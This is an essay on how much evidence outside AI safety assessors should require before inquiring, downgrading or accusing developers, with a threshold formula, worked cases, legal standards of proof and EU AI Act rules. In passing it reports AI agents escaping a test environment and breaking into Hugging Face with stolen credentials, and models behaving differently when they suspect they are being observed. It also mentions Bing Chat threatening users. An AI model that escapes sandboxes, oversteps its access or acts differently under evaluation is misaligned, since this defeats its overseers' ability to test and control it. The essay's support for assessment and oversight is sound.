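# How Much Evidence Third-Party AI Safety Assessors Should Require Before Acting

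## What assessors do, and what a standard of evidence is

Third-party AI safety assessors are outside bodies that rate, test, audit or investigate AI developers, the companies that build AI models. Some are nonprofits, some are businesses and a few are government agencies. Customers, investors, insurers and lawmakers have to decide how far to trust a developer. Hardly any of them can examine how a developer works internally, so they rely on assessors, who can see at least a little more.

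Assessment is mostly slow work, and accusations can surface before it is finished. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a hacking incident. OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

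Suppose an assessor had a favourable rating of OpenAI on its website that morning. If Korbak's account is right, the company punished an employee for talking to an outside investigator, and every assessment that relied on the candour of OpenAI's staff is in some doubt. If OpenAI's is right, it enforced a confidentiality rule. Both could be partly right. The assessor cannot settle the matter that day, and leaving the rating unchanged is also a decision, because readers keep relying on it. So the assessor needs to know how sure it must be before it acts, and whether it must be equally sure before making a phone call and before making a public accusation.

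### What each kind of assessor can see

Sorting assessors by what they can look at gives roughly four kinds: compilers of scorecards, model evaluators, auditors with inside access, and incident investigators. Job titles are less useful because, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warned, people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and "assurance" interchangeably.

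Scorecard compilers grade developers on public information: safety policies, the documents that accompany a new model, news reports, and sometimes a questionnaire that the developer chooses to fill in. They can cover companies that would never give an auditor access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products, which reveal little about the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. A scorecard compiler assessing Korbak's allegation has little evidence beyond two conflicting statements.

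Model evaluators run tests on a model and record what it does. They usually do this through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Their evidence is direct, and they can often repeat the test. But it covers only the model, and only the version the developer gives them. Until recently that was often the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that is about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on it. In the incident that METR investigated, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo does this kind of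 evaluation as a business and has a stake in arguing for deeper access, but that doesn't weaken its point about timing.

API tests alone also cannot identify some of the most serious risks, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute made this argument in April, in comments on draft EU rules that would give official evaluators access to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the systems that host the model, along with the same level of access as the developer's own employees. A model may also behave differently for a tester than for other users. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, described work by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which kept the tasks the same and varied only who the model believed it was talking to. Answers tended to be more cautious with supposed employees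 of AI labs, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the shift harder to catch.

Auditors with inside access look at the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues would give them access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. The depth of access would depend on the assurance level, a stated degree of confidence in the audit's conclusion. In practice, auditors get less access. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors" inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed free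 to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people beyond the pre-approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

The argument over staff access matters for allegations because a claim about what managers knew or ordered is hard to check from documents alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is the same as giving them nothing, and that auditors need access to people first. But that access may also reduce the independence that makes an auditor's findings useful. Chiodo worries that auditors who get a desk and go to the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise colleagues who have become friends.

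Incident investigators reconstruct what happened after something has gone wrong. METR did this for the Hugging Face break-in and published a detailed report in late August. An investigator may learn more about one event than an auditor learns about the whole company, but very little about anything else. Investigators also depend heavily on employees who are willing to talk. The three researchers wrote that they feared the handling of their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI. If they are right, the next investigator will learn less, whatever the real reason for the firings.

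One organisation can do several of these jobs. METR evaluates models, investigated the break-in and is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. These roles give it more information than most assessors have, but it may learn things in one role that it has no right to use in another.

### What an assessor can do about a claim

An assessor that hears a serious claim has more choices than silence and accusation. In rough order of severity, it can:

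1. ask the developer about the claim privately;
2. open an inquiry, which means assigning staff, requesting documents and interviews, and keeping a record;
3. issue a notice of review, a public statement that a rating or conclusion may change, before anyone has settled the facts (credit rating agencies do this routinely);
4. qualify a conclusion, by leaving it in place and stating which part of it is now in doubt;
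5. downgrade, that is, lower a published rating or level of confidence;
6. withdraw the assessment, so that nobody relies on it any longer;
7. refer the matter to a regulator, who may have legal power to demand evidence;
8. publish a finding of wrongdoing, for instance that the developer deceived the public.

The order is only rough. A confidential referral may hurt a developer less at first than a public downgrade, but the assessor cannot retract it or control what follows. An assessor that withdraws makes no accusation, but it can leave customers with less information than a low rating would give them.

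Even asking a company about a concern privately can have drawbacks. NPR reported that, under the terms Apollo Research described for its work at OpenAI, assessors who hear from an employee outside the pre-approved list must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to raise a concern quietly might reasonably decide not to. An assessor who takes the concern to the company may also unintentionally reveal who raised it.

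There is a difference of kind between the middle of this list and the end of it. An assessor who issues a notice of review or qualifies a conclusion is describing the state of its own knowledge. "We can no longer vouch for this" can be true even if the allegation turns out to be false. An assessor who publishes a finding of wrongdoing is describing what other people did, and if the allegation is false then so is the finding. (Notices of review do damage too, because readers tend to assume the worst. But the assessor can word them so that they stay accurate however the facts come out.)

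### Allegations, leaks, lawsuits and findings

An allegation is a claim of fact or wrongdoing that the assessor has not yet checked. Korbak's account of the firing and OpenAI's statement that the three researchers broke its policies are both allegations. A company's denial is also an unchecked claim, and an official tone does not make it better supported.

A leak is non-public information released without the developer's permission. In late September 2026, the New York Times reported on internal OpenAI emails. According to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the emails showed executives pressing for faster model testing, and the story was about staff security concerns that went unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in. The emails are a leak if they reached the newspaper without OpenAI's consent, as seems likely. Leaked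 documents can be genuine and still mislead, because whoever released them chose which ones to release.

A pending lawsuit is a set of allegations on which no court has yet ruled. Duball described a class action over the same break-in. A legal advocacy group and a law firm filed it in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud law. The filing shows that somebody will put their name to the claim and that a lawyer has found a law to fit it, but not that the claim is true.

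A verified finding is a conclusion that the assessor has checked for itself against direct evidence and can defend, with its limits stated. If a newspaper has authenticated a set of emails, the assessor has good reason to take them seriously, but it is relying on the newspaper's finding until it does some checking of its own. The limits matter as much as the checking. For example, an investigator who has read the agents' logs may be able to state what the agents did but have no finding about what executives knew.

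### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker may treat it as established. Courts and official investigators have long used a range of standards, with stricter ones for decisions that affect someone more seriously.

| Standard | Where it applies | Rough probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable suspicion | A US police officer may briefly stop and question someone | About 30% |
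| Reasonable grounds to believe | Arrest warrants at the International Criminal Court; many UN commissions of inquiry | About 45% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | Just over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Civil fraud in many US states; involuntary psychiatric commitment | About 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% or more |

Most of the figures in the table are approximate averages from a survey, published by the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff in 1982, in which US federal judges put a percentage on each standard. But for "reasonable grounds to believe", the table uses the judges' figure for "probable cause", the closest American standard, and for preponderance it uses the definition, "more likely than not", instead of the judges' average of about 55%.

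Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that point to wrongdoing, which is more than a hunch and much less than proof. Reasonable grounds to believe requires enough reliable information that a sensible person could conclude the alleged event happened, even though other explanations remain possible. Preponderance means that the evidence for the claim outweighs the evidence against it, even slightly. Clear and convincing evidence must make the claim highly probable. Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no sensible alternative explanation.

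The percentages are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Courts seldom use them, and some reject them. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that probable cause cannot be expressed as a percentage. Judges who do offer numbers disagree. When Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, polled the judges on his court in 1978, their figures for "beyond reasonable doubt" ranged from 76% to 95%.

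A standard of proof is arguably not just a matter of probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The odds are slightly better than even that any given spectator sneaked in. Yet hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win a lawsuit against a spectator on those numbers alone, because they include no evidence about that spectator in particular. The same problem arises for assessors. Someone who thinks that most AI developers exaggerate their safety testing will think any given developer probably does, before reading anything about it. That belief may be a good reason to ask the developer questions, but it is a bad basis for publishing a finding that this developer exaggerated.

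An assessor cannot put witnesses under oath or send anyone to prison, so it does not have to copy courts' standards of evidence exactly. But it can adopt the habit of stating which standard it used. UN commissions of inquiry, for example, often write that they have "reasonable grounds to believe" something happened. A reader who knows the phrase understands that the commission found real evidence but was less certain than a criminal court would have to be to convict.

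### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have faced a similar problem for much longer. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower, usually a company or a government, is to repay its debts. It is given as a letter grade, which at S&P runs from AAA down to D, for default. Grades of BBB− and above (Baa3 at Moody's, a rival agency) count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Because many pension funds and insurers face limits on holding junk, a small downgrade across that line can push them to sell. Until about 1970 investors paid for ratings by subscription. Since then borrowers have mostly paid for their own, which gives agencies a reason to be lenient. AI assessment is fairly similar. An outside body, often with a fee and confidential information from the company it judges, publishes a short verdict that strangers act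 on, and it learns of rumours and lawsuits long before the facts are established. Agencies also have written rules for handling such early reports, and decades of ratings that anyone can compare with what borrowers later did, both of which AI assessors mostly lack. The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking grades against outcomes, because a default is a public event with a date, while an AI assessor may never get such a clear sign that its grade was wrong.

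### Outside assessment in December 2026

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Proposals differ widely on what outside assessors should do. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* sorts them into audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a single testing entity, government approval before release, and assessors placed inside companies. It also cites, as a warning, a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

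On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, along with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could still redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the November programme falls short of Altman's pledge, but still considers the programme good news and its four assessors credible. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. This is true, but it also leaves the company to write the terms.

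The broadest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended; an internal team that checks those controls; an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work; and an independent board committee that receives reports on all three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal duties, and Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

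It also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how they will put the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

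The December 31 deadline is therefore a deadline for hiring. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A signed contract would apparently be enough to meet the deadline. OpenAI already says its four November agreements meet its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. The dated commitments do not cover what an auditor may see, what it may publish, or how sure it must be before it reports that a control has failed.

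## Setting a separate threshold for each action

An assessor with an unverified allegation can raise a false alarm by acting on a claim that proves untrue, or miss a warning by failing to act on one that proves true. Requiring more evidence makes false alarms rarer but missed warnings more common. The right amount of evidence therefore depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other, and this is very different for a phone call than for a public accusation.

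### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the allegation is true, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed warning. An assessor that acts makes a mistake only if the claim is false, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F. An assessor that holds back makes a mistake only if the claim is true, so the expected cost of holding back is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

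p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, the lowest probability at which a response is worth its risk of error. The threshold is 50% if a false alarm and a missed warning do equal harm, and 90% if a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a missed warning.

The idea comes from law. In 1968 John Kaplan, a Stanford law professor, argued that a jury's decision should reflect the expected harm of its two possible mistakes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a set of notes for a philosophy of law course, gives his formula as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the same as the earlier formula, with Dg in place of M and Di in place of F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal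 Probabilism* calculates a threshold of 90% if convicting an innocent person is nine times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one, which might suit a criminal trial, and 50% if the two are equally harmful, which might suit a civil one.

The encyclopedia also notes that this version counts the harm from mistakes but not the benefits of correct decisions. The simplest fix is to define both F and M as differences. F is then how much worse the outcome is if the assessor acts on a false claim than if it doesn't act, and M is how much worse the outcome is if it ignores a true claim than if it acts. Both should include harm to the public, harm to the developer and damage to the assessor's credibility.

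An assessor's error rate depends on the strength of the claims it receives as well as on its threshold. Suppose an assessor issues a notice of review whenever a claim has at least a 20% chance of being true, and the claims it acts on have a 30% chance on average. About seven in ten of its notices will then concern claims that are false, even if it follows its rule perfectly. Readers should know this before the first notice appears, or they will mistake those notices for errors in applying the rule.

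### Four worked cases

Suppose a former employee says that a developer left failed tests out of a published safety report. The table gives illustrative numbers for the downsides of four possible responses. Only the ratio within each row matters.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Cost of a missed warning (M) | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private inquiry | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Notice of review | 10 | 40 | 20% |
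| Downgrade | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Public finding of deception | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A private inquiry into a false claim wastes a few hours and irritates the developer, which is much less harmful than missing the easiest chance to find out about a true one. A 2% chance that the claim is true is therefore enough to justify asking. This assumes that asking does no other harm. If the question would reveal who complained, F might be ten times larger, and the threshold would rise to 17%.

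If an assessor issues a notice of review by mistake, the developer loses some business and the assessor loses some trust, though both can recover much of it once the assessor lifts the notice. A mistaken downgrade does more damage and takes longer to reverse. The 50:50 ratio is defensible only as a default. It is based on the assumption that an undeserved good rating wrongs the readers who rely on it as much as an undeserved bad rating wrongs the developer.

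M is low in the last row, even though deception is the most serious thing on the list, because M measures only what the assessor loses by not taking this particular step. If the assessor has already downgraded the developer, customers have been warned. Accusing the developer of deception adds a public record, and perhaps some accountability, but less protection than the downgrade did. A false accusation, however, does harm that a correction seldom repairs.

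If the probability that the employee is right is 30%, holding back from the private inquiry has an expected loss of 14.7 (0.3 × 49) and asking has an expected loss of 0.7, so the assessor asks. For the notice, the figures are 12 for holding back and 7 for acting, so the assessor issues one. For the downgrade they are 15 and 35, and for the public finding 6 and 56, so it does neither. The same evidence justifies only two of the four actions, and the assessor doesn't have to decide whether it believes the employee.

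### When the harm could be catastrophic

If the missing tests concerned whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, every M in the table might be ten times larger. The thresholds would then fall to 0.2% for an inquiry, about 2.4% for a notice, and 9% for a downgrade, which are low but defensible. The threshold for a public finding of deception would fall to 29%, which is absurd because an assessor that published at 29% would expect to be wrong in seven cases out of ten.

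The mistake is multiplying the last M. A notice or a downgrade already protects people by warning them about a dangerous model. Accusing the developer of lying adds little to that protection, so catastrophic stakes hardly change the cost of leaving the accusation out. An assessor also cannot honestly publish a finding that it thinks is probably false, and no cost ratio should override that limit.

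High stakes alone do not lower a threshold. In *Burden of Proof*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (2012) points out that in trials for serious crimes, wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both do more harm. If both harms grow in the same proportion, the threshold stays the same. It should change only when one error becomes worse relative to the other. In Kaplow's example, a driving examiner should be much surer of an applicant who will carry hazardous materials than of one who wants an ordinary licence.

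When the possible harm is irreversible, failing to act is usually a worse mistake than acting unnecessarily. An assessor can lift a mistaken notice within a month, but nobody can recall model weights once thieves have copied them.

### When it pays to wait

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting, but usually an assessor can also wait and learn more. Waiting may have what economists call quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD credits the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Quasi-option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The OECD adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when somebody invests in equipment with only one use. A published accusation also has an irreversible cost. So irreversibility can be a reason to wait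 or a reason to act, depending on whether the assessor's action or the harm would be harder to undo.

For an assessor, delay is worthwhile only if evidence likely to change the decision will arrive before the harm does.

Take timing first. Suppose the employee's claim is now 60% likely to be true, so a downgrade at 50:50 costs is justified. In two weeks the assessor will receive test logs that will settle the matter. If it downgrades today, its expected cost is 0.4 × 50, or 20. If it waits, it loses only if the claim is true and the harm comes before the logs. At a 10% chance of that happening first, the expected cost of waiting is 0.6 × 50 × 0.1, or 3, so it should wait. If the harm would be ten times worse, waiting costs 30, and it should downgrade now. (It can also issue a notice of review while it waits, which reduces the cost of waiting because readers are already on their guard.)

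The new evidence also has to be able to change the decision. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test result can move a reasonable person's belief. Suppose the allegation is that a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, twice the rate the developer reported. The assessor thinks the allegation is 25% likely to be true and plans to run 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark. By Kaur's figures, a completely clean result would lower that 25% to only about 20.4%, and a single harmful output would raise it to about 34%. Either result would leave the assessor between the 20% threshold for a notice and the 50% threshold for a downgrade, where it began. Justifying a downgrade would take at least two harmful outputs, and the chance of that is roughly one in twenty, so waiting a month for this test would be close to pointless.

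A sharper test could be well worth the delay. Kaur also considers a procedure that would draw out the harmful behaviour 90% of the time if the worse hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. One run would move the probability of the worse hypothesis from 25% to either 75% or less than 4%, and those two results call for different responses.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a larger decision, when AI developers should pause to do safety research. Stronger models might make the research more productive, which is a reason to pause later. But a later pause is better only if the extra protection it brings outweighs the protection lost in the meantime plus any added danger during the pause itself. An assessor that says it is "awaiting further information" should make the same comparison.

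### Three positions on how much evidence to require

Some people think an assessor should act only on verified findings. The most familiar reason is fairness. A developer should not lose customers over something it did not do, and it can hardly defend itself against a vague claim. Requiring verification also protects the assessor's credibility, which it needs most when it has something alarming to report, and makes it harder for others to use the assessor to harm a developer. Kaplow considers governments that take political opponents to court, and suggests that a demanding standard is especially valuable where the accuser can concentrate its resources on one target or fabricate evidence. Rival developers and embittered former employees have less power than a government, but they could easily forge an email.

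The developer holds most of the evidence, so if the assessor may act only on verified claims, the developer decides when it can act. Delay can also be ruinous. Credit agencies kept Enron at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. And some claims about AI may not be verifiable with responsible methods. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to humans losing control of AI systems, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy themselves. It judged none of the eight "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real-world use. The researchers suggest that no responsible experiment may be able to do so for the most dangerous properties, in which case an assessor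 that required such proof could not act until after an accident.

Others would act early, on weak evidence, when the stakes are high. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators should do this because decisive information about a complex system may arrive only after intervention has become more expensive or less effective. It adds that where harm can spread exponentially, delay can be orders of magnitude worse than acting early. The paper draws on the precautionary principle from environmental and health policy, which often requires anyone proposing a risky activity to prove first that it is safe. In complex systems, a good record so far is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

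Acting early protects people when the warning is right, but if assessors do it often, most of their warnings will be wrong and people will stop listening. Uuk and colleagues take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. When evidence of an irreversible harm is weak, they advise investing in better evidence without raising alarm, dismissing the risk, or taking resources from better-documented risks.

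That is close to the remaining position, which matches the standard of evidence to the action. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) states the general principle that the confidence a decision requires should depend on how much is at stake and how much worse some errors would be than others. If the evidence falls short, the decision-maker can gather more, put temporary safeguards in place or admit that the decision is not yet warranted. In medicine, as Kaplow notes, a doctor may suggest vitamins to a patient who probably won't benefit from them, but wants to be nearly certain before starting a dangerous cancer treatment.

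Matching seems to be the best of the three for an assessor, largely because it keeps what is right in the other two. It requires strong proof for accusations, where fairness matters most, and very little for questions, where speed matters most. Its weakness is that an assessor can always find some response mild enough for the evidence it has. If a developer receives five notices of review in a year and none is ever resolved, together they amount to an accusation, so each notice needs an end date.

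### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments have been arguing over the same question. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said any approach must rest on empirical evidence. That year the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

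Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard keeps the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many take industry money. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used uncertainty to delay regulation for years. They quote S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also objected that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect.

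Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to keep records or report incidents. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence and impose little burden if the danger proves imaginary. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments as of February 2025.

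By mid-2025, Bommasani's group had asked governments for several similar measures: encouraging testing before release, requiring more disclosure, monitoring harm after release and legally protecting outside researchers who act in good faith. The group acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to block action. Several of the group's members listed their ties to companies. The group also recommended agreeing in advance on which evidence would trigger which response, so that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what to do if that evidence appears.

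The remaining dispute is mostly about binding restrictions. Bommasani's group wants policy to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines already make possible. The size of that risk depends heavily on what the AI is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI organisations use the concept widely but inconsistently, each choosing its own baseline. The same model might add very little risk compared with a rival's dangerous model but a great deal compared with a search engine.

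Both sides already accept that a demand for records needs less proof than a ban, which is a rough version of the threshold formula. Requesting documents is an assessor's equivalent of a process rule, and a downgrade is the equivalent of a ban. Insufficient evidence may therefore be a good reason to reject a proposed downgrade, but it is a bad reason to reject a request for the evidence.

### Objections to the formula

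Nobody can measure F and M, so the percentages rest on guesses, as do other standards. A rule that requires 90% certainty for everything treats every false alarm as nine times worse than a missed warning, whether or not its author meant that. Errors in the guesses often don't change the decision. If the true F for a downgrade is double the figure in the table, the threshold moves from 50% to 67%, and if it is half, to 33%. A claim at 10% or 90% leads to the same decision at all three thresholds, so assessors only need to debate F and M for claims near the threshold.

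A related worry is that numbers lend false authority. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Laurence Tribe argued that lawyers greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials, and he feared that jurors following formulas would forget to exercise humane judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that thresholds can vary with the circumstances of a case, and that they can clarify what a standard is for even if nobody calculates with them in court. An assessor should probably take this middle course by publishing its thresholds as rough bands, with the reasons for them. It should also do so early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* puts setting decision criteria before assessing the risk. The order matters because someone who picks a cost ratio after reading the allegation can pick the one that gives the answer they wanted.

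A more damaging objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm can justify anything. If a missed warning would be a million times worse than a false alarm, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and an anonymous message with no details might clear it. One reply is that M should include only the harm that the response would prevent. A nonprofit's downgrade would not stop a catastrophe by itself, and if it lowers the chance of one by a hundredth of a percent, M should include only a hundredth of a percent of the catastrophe's harm. Another reply is to require some real evidence before multiplying probabilities by harms. Uuk and colleagues' ratings measure the quality and direction of evidence, not probability, so a study with a serious flaw in its methods counts as "speculative" however frightening its subject. An assessor could adopt a similar rule, under which a bare possibility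 would justify at most a private question, and the size of the harm could lower other thresholds only if a specific, checkable fact supported the claim. This gives up some expected value on paper, but it prevents people from forcing a downgrade simply by describing a bigger disaster.

Developers might also complain that variable thresholds are unfair, and Kaplan's version gives some grounds for that complaint. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Kaplan thought that the required probability would vary with the crime and even with the particular defendant. An assessor that set a lower threshold for developers it disliked would be acting unfairly. To prevent this, assessors should set thresholds by type of response and type of harm, announce them in advance and apply them to every developer. A developer's record of honesty should affect p, the probability that the allegation is true,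 but not the threshold, because that would count the record twice.

Assessors can treat developers consistently without requiring the same quality of evidence about every risk. Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control will tend to look poorly documented next to risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable. A uniform evidence requirement would then favour the developers whose problems are hardest to study.

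Kaplow's objection is the most fundamental. The formula treats the incoming cases as fixed, but people change their behaviour when they know the threshold. In a system that punishes past acts, a lower threshold deters harmful conduct but also discourages innocent conduct that resembles it. The best threshold depends on the size of each effect. Kaplow finds almost no overlap between these considerations and the ones behind a rule such as "more likely than not". A higher threshold can even produce more wrongful findings, because weaker deterrence means that more people do harm, investigators open more cases, and some of those cases end with a finding against an innocent person.

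This could happen in AI. If an assessor downgrades a developer whenever its safety team's notes on a worrying test result surface, the team will soon stop writing them. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that already warns companies about engineers who describe dangers in emails, because the emails may turn up in a lawsuit.

But Kaplow also shows that the formula works for decisions about what to allow in future, such as licensing a drug. The best threshold then depends on the likelihood of harm and how bad each kind of mistake would be, much as in medicine. Inquiries and notices of review are mostly decisions of this kind, since they concern whether people should keep relying on a developer. A public finding of deception is closer to punishment. A downgrade is a mixture, like taking away a drunk driver's licence, which penalises the driver and keeps them off the road. For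 mixed cases, Kaplow would add up both sets of effects.

Nobody has the data to do that for AI assessment, but the direction of the adjustment is often clear. Kaplow would require very strong evidence where a low bar would discourage a lot of useful activity and deter little harm, and much weaker evidence where the harm is extreme and easy to deter. A low bar would discourage staff from writing candid internal notes, which are useful, so an assessor should require more than the existence of a worrying note before it downgrades. Concealing a failed test from customers is harmful, fairly easy to deter, and has no value worth protecting, so good evidence of concealment can justify a downgrade at a lower probability than the formula alone would give.

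## The evidence thresholds already in AI law and AI scorecards

Laws in the EU, California and New York already set how much evidence certain actions require. They use phrases such as "reason to suspect" rather than percentages, and their thresholds apply to regulators, developers and employees, not to outside assessors. The people who compile safety scorecards have had to make their own rules, which are much looser.

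### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models such as the ones behind chatbots. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. It may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", according to the Commission's *Article 90*. It may also send one if it suspects that a model qualifies for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models.

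An alert must describe the facts and give reasons. This requires little certainty but quite a lot of detail. A complaint that a company is careless about safety would fail, because it identifies no particular risk. (The phrase resembles the American "reasonable suspicion", but nothing in the Act ties the two together.)

*Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says alerts should "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". An alert is not a finding against the developer, however, and Article 90 lets the European Commission decide whether to use its powers.

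One of those powers, in Article 92, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it has complied with the law. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can demand access through an API or to source code. Article 92 sets no minimum degree of suspicion for these evaluations.

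Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for the more drastic step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which the Commission need only consider necessary and appropriate. In practice, the general EU rule that official measures must be proportionate would probably require strong evidence for a recall.

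Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company that supplies one must report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident. If somebody has died, the company must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days. The more serious harm therefore shortens the deadline and lowers the evidence required, which is consistent with the threshold formula. In either case, the first report may be incomplete.

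The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that changed some of these dates, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the law postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, but rolled back nothing already in force. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, and Article 73 will probably have little effect before then. Article 55 separately requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

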